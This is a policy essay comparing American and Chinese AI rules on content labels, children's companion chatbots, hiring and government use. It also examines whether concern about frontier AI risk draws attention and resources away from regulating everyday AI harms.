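The United States has no general federal statute on AI either, but older laws apply to it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about what a chatbot does with personal data. Civil-rights law bars employers and lenders from discriminating, whether or not they use software. But in April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects rather than intent. These cases are the most likely to expose a biased program, because software has no intent to prove.

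The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces this requirement.

A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test and monitor their high-impact AI systems and to offer appeals. It exempts national security systems and does not apply to state or local governments.

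The states have gone further. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and has required them to give notice when they use AI in hiring. Illinois also forbids discrimination over family responsibilities, so the woman returning from parental leave would have a fairly good claim there.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given her more protection, because it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that make important decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. Before any court had ruled, the legislature rewrote the law, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according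 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

California passed the largest set of new laws in 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes laws on companion chatbots, automated decisions at work and independent audits of AI. Connecticut and Virginia had already passed laws on such audits.

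### The federal effort to override state laws

For a year the Trump administration has tried to stop states from setting different AI rules, but it has not yet gotten a state law struck down.

| Step | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Set up a Justice Department task force to sue states; deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
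| White House framework (March 2026) | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Recommendation only |
| FTC policy statement (July 2026) | Declare that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bar new state duties on AI developers in three areas | Bill, under revision |

In June, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The proposal would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases. The Illinois law should therefore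 survive, because its duties fall on employers, but California's new audit laws look more likely to be overridden.

On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed that federal law set only a minimum, leaving stricter state laws in place. Democrats take over the House in January, which makes a sweeping override of state laws less likely. Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can erase a state law without Congress. He is right that an executive order alone can't do it, but the lawsuits have already had some effect. Colorado weakened its law while two of them were pending.

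A formal executive agreement with China on AI, unlike the non-binding texts of 2026, could also displace state law. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. A company might be able to make the same argument against a state's AI rules.

### Five matters compared

The American column relies heavily on California, which has the most detailed rules on labels and chatbots. People in many other states have fewer protections.

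| Matter | China: duties and enforcers | United States: duties and enforcers | Purpose | How close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling of AI content | Visible mark and metadata; platforms must check. Cyberspace Administration, police and other regulators | California: hidden label and a free checking tool; platform duties from January 2027. State and local government lawyers | Both: prevent deception. China also: control false information | Close on metadata, far apart on visible marks |
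| Children and companion chatbots | Age checks, parental controls, help in a crisis, no virtual partners. Five agencies | California: safeguards against self-harm, independent audits. Families can sue | Both: protect children. China also: protect national security and public order | Fairly close |
| Hiring and credit | Explanation of important automated decisions; right to refuse fully automated ones. Regulators and courts | No discrimination; reasons for refusing credit; notices in some states. Agencies and courts | China: fair use of personal data. US: equal opportunity | Partly close |
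| Government use | Data-protection duties with wide exceptions. Mostly higher officials | Tests, monitoring and appeals for federal high-impact systems. The agencies themselves and the White House | China: orderly and secure administration. US: reliable decisions and public trust | Far apart |
| Schools | National guidance. Education officials | Student privacy laws and local policies. School districts, states and the US Department of Education | Both: learning and privacy | Similar advice, few shared duties |

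The Chinese and American rules for children match best. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the Chinese duties. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion services. Parents must be able to block characters and limit spending. If a user shows signs of planning suicide, the company must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Article 18 also requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as minors.

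California now requires chatbot companies to have safeguards against teenage suicide and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*. One of its new laws, SB 1119, adds independent child-safety audits and lets an injured child or the child's parent sue. In China, the company assesses its own service, and provincial officials review its report each year. Officials can close the service if the company refuses to correct a fault, but the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone has been harmed. A large company would probably fear a Chinese closure order most, followed by an American jury and then a Chinese fine.

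Much of the evidence for the two reports would be the same. A company active in both markets could test how its chatbot answers a child who hints at self-harm and give the results to a Californian auditor and officials in Shanghai. Each would still decide whether the results met local law.

The Chinese rules apply only to services offered to the public inside China, so MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind Talkie, can follow one set of rules for children there and another for children in Ohio. China could close this gap by applying its protections for minors to exported apps. California's law already covers chatbots offered to children in the state, wherever the developer is based.

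In hiring, Chinese law gives individuals a broader right than California's newest law does. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and can refuse a decision made by software alone. California's SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on software, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker afterwards. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). But the ban protects only people who already have a job, so our applicant would have to rely on California's discrimination law instead. The Chinese right is also limited, because it helps only people who know that software was involved.

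A shared bias test for hiring tools could cover sex and ethnicity, because both countries forbid discrimination on those grounds, but it would have to leave out some categories, such as age. American law protects workers aged 40 and over, while many Chinese employers openly refuse applicants older than 35. American lenders must give specific reasons when they turn someone down for credit, which resembles the Chinese right to an explanation. Joining these credit rules would achieve little, though, because few people borrow from a bank in the other country.

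Government use is the hardest case. China's data-protection law applies to public bodies, but an agency need not tell people about its use of their data if doing so would hinder its work. Responsibility for correcting violations usually falls to a higher-level body. The rules on generative AI cover only services for the public, so they exclude a police department's internal system. Guidelines issued in October 2025 direct agencies to use large models only to assist officials, but they give citizens no new right to complain.

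Some American laws also place fewer limits on the state than on companies. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting face scans and other biometric data, and lets people sue for damages if they do not. The law exempts state and local agencies, so it does not require the Chicago police to get the consent a shop would need before scanning someone's face.

Schools in both countries work mostly from guidance. China's education ministry said in 2025 that primary pupils should not use open-ended content generators on their own. Ohio told its school districts to adopt AI policies by July 2026 but let them decide most of the content. The Chinese chatbot rules exclude teaching services unless they involve a continuing emotional relationship, so they don't cover an arithmetic tutor but may cover a tutor that acts as a child's best friend. Teachers in the two countries could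 usefully compare results, but their regulators have almost no common legal duties to recognise.

### One image under two laws

Suppose a student in Hangzhou uses a Chinese image generator to make a realistic picture of a flooded metro station and posts it on a large American platform in February 2027.

The generator must first add a visible mark. The national labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, requires words on an edge or corner of the picture stating that AI generated or synthesised it. The letters must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels if that side measures 1,080 pixels. The student can ask for a copy without the mark, which the company may supply if its user agreement makes the student responsible for labelling, according to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The company must then keep a record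 for at least six months.

The generator must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the picture. The label is a short line of text in a field whose name contains "AIGC", for AI-generated content. It records a 1 if AI made the picture, the company's name or code, and a reference number for the picture.

A Chinese platform would also have to look for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the picture is AI-generated. If there is no label but the student admits using AI, the platform tells viewers that the picture may be AI-generated. If the student says nothing but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the picture as "suspected". The platform then writes its own details into the file.

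The American platform has no such duty under federal law. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect data about where a picture came from and show them to users, and will bar platforms from knowingly removing them. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) defines a large platform as one with more than two million monthly users. But the law exempts data that are not "compliant or interoperable with widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body, according to the text of a later amendment, AB 2713, published by CalMatters (2026).

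Most American companies that label pictures use C2PA, a specification from Adobe, Microsoft and others that attaches a signed record of how the picture was made and edited. The Chinese field uses a different format. A Chinese lawyer could argue that this format is widely adopted, since every labelling service in a country of 1.4 billion people must use it, and that a national standards agency issued it. The American platform would reply that few companies outside China can read it. No court has settled the point, because the duty does not yet apply. Until a court rules, the platform will probably feel free to ignore the Chinese label or delete it when compressing the picture.

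The visible mark is more likely to survive the upload because it is part of the picture, but it may still disappear when the student crops the corner or the platform makes a thumbnail. California bans stripping out hidden data and digital signatures, but not words printed on a picture. Even if the mark survives, it may be entirely in Chinese, so an American who sees the flooded station could easily take it for a news photograph.

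California has also moved away from visible marks. In September 2026 it dropped a requirement that AI companies give users the option of adding one, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). In the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters, the legislature says it is concerned that visible and hidden labels can contradict each other and so damage trust. Viewers of the flooded station would see this kind of conflict, with a Chinese mark in the corner and nothing in the platform's own information panel.

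### What mutual recognition would take

The two governments could start by matching the contents of the labels. The table compares the Chinese metadata field with the hidden label that SB 1000 requires from any image generator available to the public in California.

| Information | Chinese field | California's hidden label |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI was involved | Yes, possibly or suspected | Created or altered by AI |
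| Company | Name or code | Name |
| Reference number | Required | Required |
| System and version | Not included | Required |
| Time and date | Not included | Required |
| Platform that spread the content | Required | Not included |
| Protection against tampering | Optional | Must be very hard to remove or alter, where feasible |

The missing details are a fairly small problem. California lets a company supply them through a link to a permanent web page, so a Chinese company could publish a page for each reference number.

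Tampering is a more serious problem. Anyone with basic software can delete the Chinese line of text or copy it into a genuine photograph. If American platforms trusted the label in its current form, someone could pass off a real picture of police beating a protester as AI-made. The Chinese standard reserves space for a digital signature, which would reveal a forged label, but companies can choose whether to use it. Recognition would be safe only if the signature became compulsory and the two sides shared a list of companies whose signatures platforms should accept.

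A Chinese generator that Californians can use must already satisfy both laws, but the Chinese standard may make this difficult because it calls for each file to keep only one hidden metadata label. Read strictly, this could prevent a company from adding a C2PA record next to the Chinese field. The Cyberspace Administration could remove the doubt with a short notice allowing both.

The American side would not need Congress to act. If a recognised standards body, perhaps ISO, published a way to translate between the two formats, Chinese labels could count as "interoperable" under California's existing law, and platforms would then have to show them. In return, Chinese platforms would read C2PA records and treat them as proof that a picture is AI-made, instead of relying on the user to declare it or a detector to flag it.

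Governments would need to keep information about users out of the exchange. The Chinese measures require companies to share labelling information to help fight crime, and Chinese services generally know their users' real names. An American viewer could not identify the student from a reference number, but the company that issued it may be able to. Any agreement should therefore cover only the label and give neither government access to the company's records.

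Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's law, has worked on a similar arrangement with Europe. In his *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the experts who led work on the EU's labelling code say its rules align with California's. This is encouraging evidence that a state can match its labels with a foreign system without a treaty. It is weaker evidence for a match with China, because Californian and European officials were writing their rules at the same time and talking to each other.

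### Political control, free speech and fifty states

The main obstacle is that Chinese rules protect people and control politics in the same articles. Article 8 of the chatbot rules forbids content that encourages suicide, and also "historical nihilism", a phrase officials use for unwelcome accounts of the Communist Party's past. A chatbot is complying with the article when it talks a teenager out of self-harm and also when it refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. If an American regulator accepted a Chinese certificate of compliance with the whole article, it would be endorsing the political censorship along with the suicide prevention.

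American courts would not allow a comparable rule. The First Amendment protects false and offensive speech in most cases, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI fakes of election candidates. xAI is also fighting a California disclosure law, which makes companies reveal what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that xAI lost a request to suspend the law and appealed. Requiring a company to attach a factual, hidden label is easier to defend than a ban on speech, but a negotiator couldn't promise Beijing that every such rule would survive in court.

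The negotiator also could not make commitments for the states. The Cyberspace Administration can change a national rule after consulting a few ministries, while California's legislature might ignore a request from Trump's Treasury. A state can't make a treaty with China, but it can cooperate in weaker ways. In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a climate declaration in Beijing with the National Development and Reform Commission, one of the five bodies that issued the chatbot rules. He could sign a similar declaration on labels, but it would not bind Texas.

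The reply, as with worldwide rules, is that officials can leave out the political content. Xiao proposes making the two countries' provenance and watermarking technologies work together, and thinks the obstacles are more political than technical. The Chinese standard lists risks by category, so a joint test of chatbots could include the categories for discrimination by sex or ethnicity and leave out all eight that concern socialist values.

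Child safety can be separated most cleanly from the rest of the Chinese file. A team in each country could run the same few hundred simulated conversations between a chatbot and a child in distress, and count how often the chatbot offered help. An American official could accept those results without accepting anything else in the file.

Joint rules should also work for fraud if the governments define the offence narrowly. Both countries punish criminals who clone a finance chief's voice to steal money. But Chinese police also punish people for spreading "rumours", so an agreement on "harmful false information" could lead American companies to help them find a critic of the government. Limiting the agreement to deception for financial gain would avoid most of this risk.

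Labels lie somewhere in between. When China issued its rules, a Cyberspace Administration spokesperson said they were meant to end the misuse of generative AI, and the state-run newspaper report that IPTC quotes also mentions the spread of false information. The California legislature's reasons overlap with these. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) lists sexual deepfakes, scams and political disinformation. But governments can use labels differently even when the format is the same. A labelled cartoon of the president stays online in California with a note about its origin, while a platform in China can use the label on a cartoon of Xi to find every copy and delete it. Beijing already has that power over Chinese platforms without a common format, and American platforms could refuse to treat a label as a reason to remove anything.

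## Whether attention to frontier risk leaves everyday AI out

Officials will join up their rules on labels or chatbots only if they give the work time and money, and some critics think fear of superintelligence uses up both. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. Complaints like this can mean three different things:

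- Laws and agreements about frontier AI do not cover everyday AI.
- Concern about frontier risk takes attention away from everyday harm.
- Frontier rules weaken or replace the rules that protect people from everyday AI.

### How much of the frontier texts concerns routine use

Frontier AI laws cover very little everyday AI. California's SB 53 is the easiest to check because it sets out its duties in detail. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

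*California SB 53* (2025) gives large developers roughly eight duties, only one of which touches routine use. When a developer releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions, and give people a way to contact it. The others require it to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, keep the plan up to date, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and send the state summaries about models it uses in-house. It must also report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

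If the restrictions ruled out ranking job applicants, the retail chain in the earlier example could at least read those restrictions. But the law does not require the developer to test for bias or to answer the rejected applicant's complaint.

The law's threshold for a catastrophe excludes nearly all everyday harm. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The video-call fraud against Arup took $25 million, a fortieth of that sum. The duty to report incidents can apply to a single injury, but only if the developer lost control of the model or someone gained unauthorised access to its weights. That duty would probably not cover a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to hurt himself.

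The federal government's voluntary tests are even narrower. They measure advanced models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the framework it finalised in August, so outsiders could not check what else it covered.

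The table groups related duties together, so another reader might reach slightly different totals.

| Text | Contents | How much concerns routine use? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Eight groups of duties for developers | One group, in part |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Fifteen articles | No article sets rules for it; existing uses may continue |
| US-China talks since 2023 | Nine commitments or statements | None names it; the wording of five could include it |
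| Global Call for AI Red Lines | A request for agreed limits, with no fixed list | A few of the examples |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary tests of hacking ability | Unknown without the text |

Governments sometimes leave everyday AI out on purpose. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide published before the Bletchley summit, said the meeting would focus on misuse and loss of control. It said bias, misinformation and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home. It named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima process, started by the G7 group of rich democracies.

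This division of work is sensible for Britain, which belongs to all four bodies handling the everyday subjects. China was invited to discuss frontier AI at Bletchley, but it belongs to none of the four, so Chinese and American officials do not meet as members in those bodies.

### What headlines about extinction do to other worries

Hardly any research has tested whether worrying about one AI risk makes people worry less about another. The best evidence comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran with 10,800 people in 2024, published in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

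Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. They registered their 69 hypotheses in advance and, because there were so many, corrected the results for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

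The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The next table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms. A negative number would suggest that the headlines distracted people from those harms.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier result | Result in Study 3 |
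|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | +0.18 in Study 1, significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| How large would the impact be? (1–10) | −0.42 in Study 2, just short of significant after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| How likely are they? (1–10) | +0.36 in Study 2, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics, and it did not reappear in Study 3. That study deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Whichever headlines they had read, people still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

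Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, goes further in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, arguing that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. The rise of 0.18 in Study 1 fits his view, but the weaker result in Study 3 leaves it unproven.

The experiments have limits too. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for years. They could also give every harm a high rating, so the ratings don't show which one they would deal with first.

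*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers the charge that warnings of extinction attract investors with a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted investors, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. It accepts that executives who oppose regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of existential risk made those executives prominent.

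### Legislators, funders and diplomats

A survey of the public cannot show how institutions divide their time and money. A person can worry about both bias and extinction, but a committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has only so much to spend. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published in September, says the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

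Nobody appears to have tested that argument by comparing legislative calendars, research grants or news coverage before and after 2023, when extinction became a common subject in AI policy. No outside team appears to have repeated the headline experiment either. Researchers could try it on local officials, who have some power and have answered surveys about AI before, as *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports for 2022 and 2023.

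California regulated everyday AI while it was also working on catastrophic risk. In the session that produced SB 53, its legislature passed more than a dozen other AI bills, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The governor signed laws on companion chatbots, shared pricing algorithms, sexual deepfakes and police reports written with AI. Another law stops companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. This is only a partial test, because the legislature might have passed even more without SB 53.

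California's governor vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated automated decisions about workers. The veto alone doesn't show that he cared more about frontier AI, because he had signed many other rules on everyday AI, and the state passed a law on automated discipline and dismissal a year later. In other states, the law firm ZwillGen (2025) found some legislatures considering frontier bills and others concentrating on chatbots, mental health treatment or automated decisions.

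Experts on AI risk do not seem preoccupied with one danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three of 24 risk areas that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. These are opinions, though, and funders may spend differently.

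Frontier risk most plausibly competes with everyday AI for attention in diplomacy, where places and time are scarce. The Bletchley summit lasted two days and had room for about 100 participants, so the host had to leave subjects out. But the focus on frontier risk did not last, and by the Paris summit of 2025 the hosts had made jobs and access central.

The same reasoning applies to Bessent's sessions with He Lifeng. If they spend an hour discussing AI agents that escape human control, they have an hour less to discuss AI that screens job applicants. Yet Washington and Beijing had no official AI dialogue before they met in Geneva over frontier risk, and if they dropped that subject, they might well stop talking about AI altogether.

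### Whether frontier laws override other laws

SB 53 leaves nearly all other rules in place. Its duties are "cumulative", so a company must still obey every other law that applies to it. The one exception is that SB 53 overrides rules adopted in 2025 or later by California's cities, counties and other local agencies on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Because the exception covers only catastrophic risk, a city could still regulate hiring software.

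The FRONTIER Act in Congress shows how different drafting could do harm. If this bill, named after frontier AI, overrode California's new child-safety audits of companion chatbots, children would lose a protection. But the motive would more likely be a desire for a single national standard than fear of superintelligence.

### The British and American safety institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute dropped part of its work on everyday harm. When it launched in 2023, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as one of four early priorities for testing. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative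 for the Bletchley summit, told a UK Parliament committee that he considered unacceptable bias a safety risk.

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. His account doesn't match the remit published in 2023, but it may describe what the staff had been doing in practice, if they had spent little time on bias.

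In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people who develop ways to reduce discrimination. The Challenge is useful, but it doesn't replace a public laboratory with access to unreleased models. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

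Fear of superintelligence does not explain this change well. The government that warned most loudly about losing control of AI had put bias in the institute's remit, and a later government removed it while promoting security and economic growth. The renamed institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute therefore still works on some harms to ordinary people, but it no longer focuses on discrimination.

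The American institute changed for more openly political reasons. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

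The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but "super intelligence" here again means AI in general, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

The small budget of the US centre for AI safety suggests that frontier risk is not taking resources from everyday AI in Washington. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November it still had no permanent leader. Its entire budget would not go far if spent on overseeing benefits software and hiring tools across fifty states.

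The centre is also losing some of its independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a bill to establish the centre in law cleared a House committee in June. For now, the Trump administration relies largely on companies to police themselves, so everyday AI has not lost much regulation to frontier risk.

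### One European law with two timetables

The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of AI, but its timetable appears to support the critics. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and access to benefits, were due to start that month, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. If the retail chain opened a branch in Lyon, the duties meant to protect its job applicants would start sixteen months later than planned, while the developer of its model could already be fined.

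The Act's history makes the distraction argument less convincing. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, was mainly about uses of AI, and legislators added most of the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The first prohibitions to apply, in February 2025, also concerned uses, banning social scoring and, with some exceptions, software that infers people's emotions at work or in school.

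Industry pressure contributed to the delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. But they wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk uses, so their letter alone can't explain why the EU delayed only one set of duties.

The other reason was that the rules for high-risk systems were less ready than those for general-purpose models. Experts finished a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, but the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards for high-risk systems. Many governments had also failed to name the national authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules. The missing standards gave companies a respectable argument for the delay they already wanted, and the Commission cited the same problem when it proposed the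 delay in November 2025.

There is no good evidence that concern about frontier risk caused the postponement. That concern may have had a smaller effect, because the Commission built a central office for general-purpose models, while much of the work on everyday uses depended on national governments and standards committees, which were slower.

### China's order, and tests that serve both purposes

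China regulated everyday AI before it turned to frontier risk. Its rules on recommendation algorithms were more than two years old in September 2024, when a national standards committee published a voluntary safety framework that discussed loss of control. Interest in frontier risk did not stop China from regulating everyday AI, since its rules on labels, face scans and companion chatbots all came later.

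China's experience shows that a state can work on both frontier risk and everyday AI. Other states may not do the same, because Beijing was motivated by political control, a motive that an American legislature lacks.

The two subjects also overlap in testing. Suppose testers trying to get instructions for making a pathogen find that a model's safeguards fail after a long conversation. The same weakness could let a teenager get advice on self-harm. If the developer fixes it properly, every tutor and companion chatbot built on the model becomes safer. The European rules also connect the two subjects by requiring developers of general-purpose models to tell the companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do.

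Testers are much less likely to find a fault they aren't looking for. A model can refuse every request about pathogens and still give a woman a lower score because she took a year of parental leave. The British institute's 2023 plan included tests for biased outputs, which might have caught this bias before the retail chain bought access to the model.
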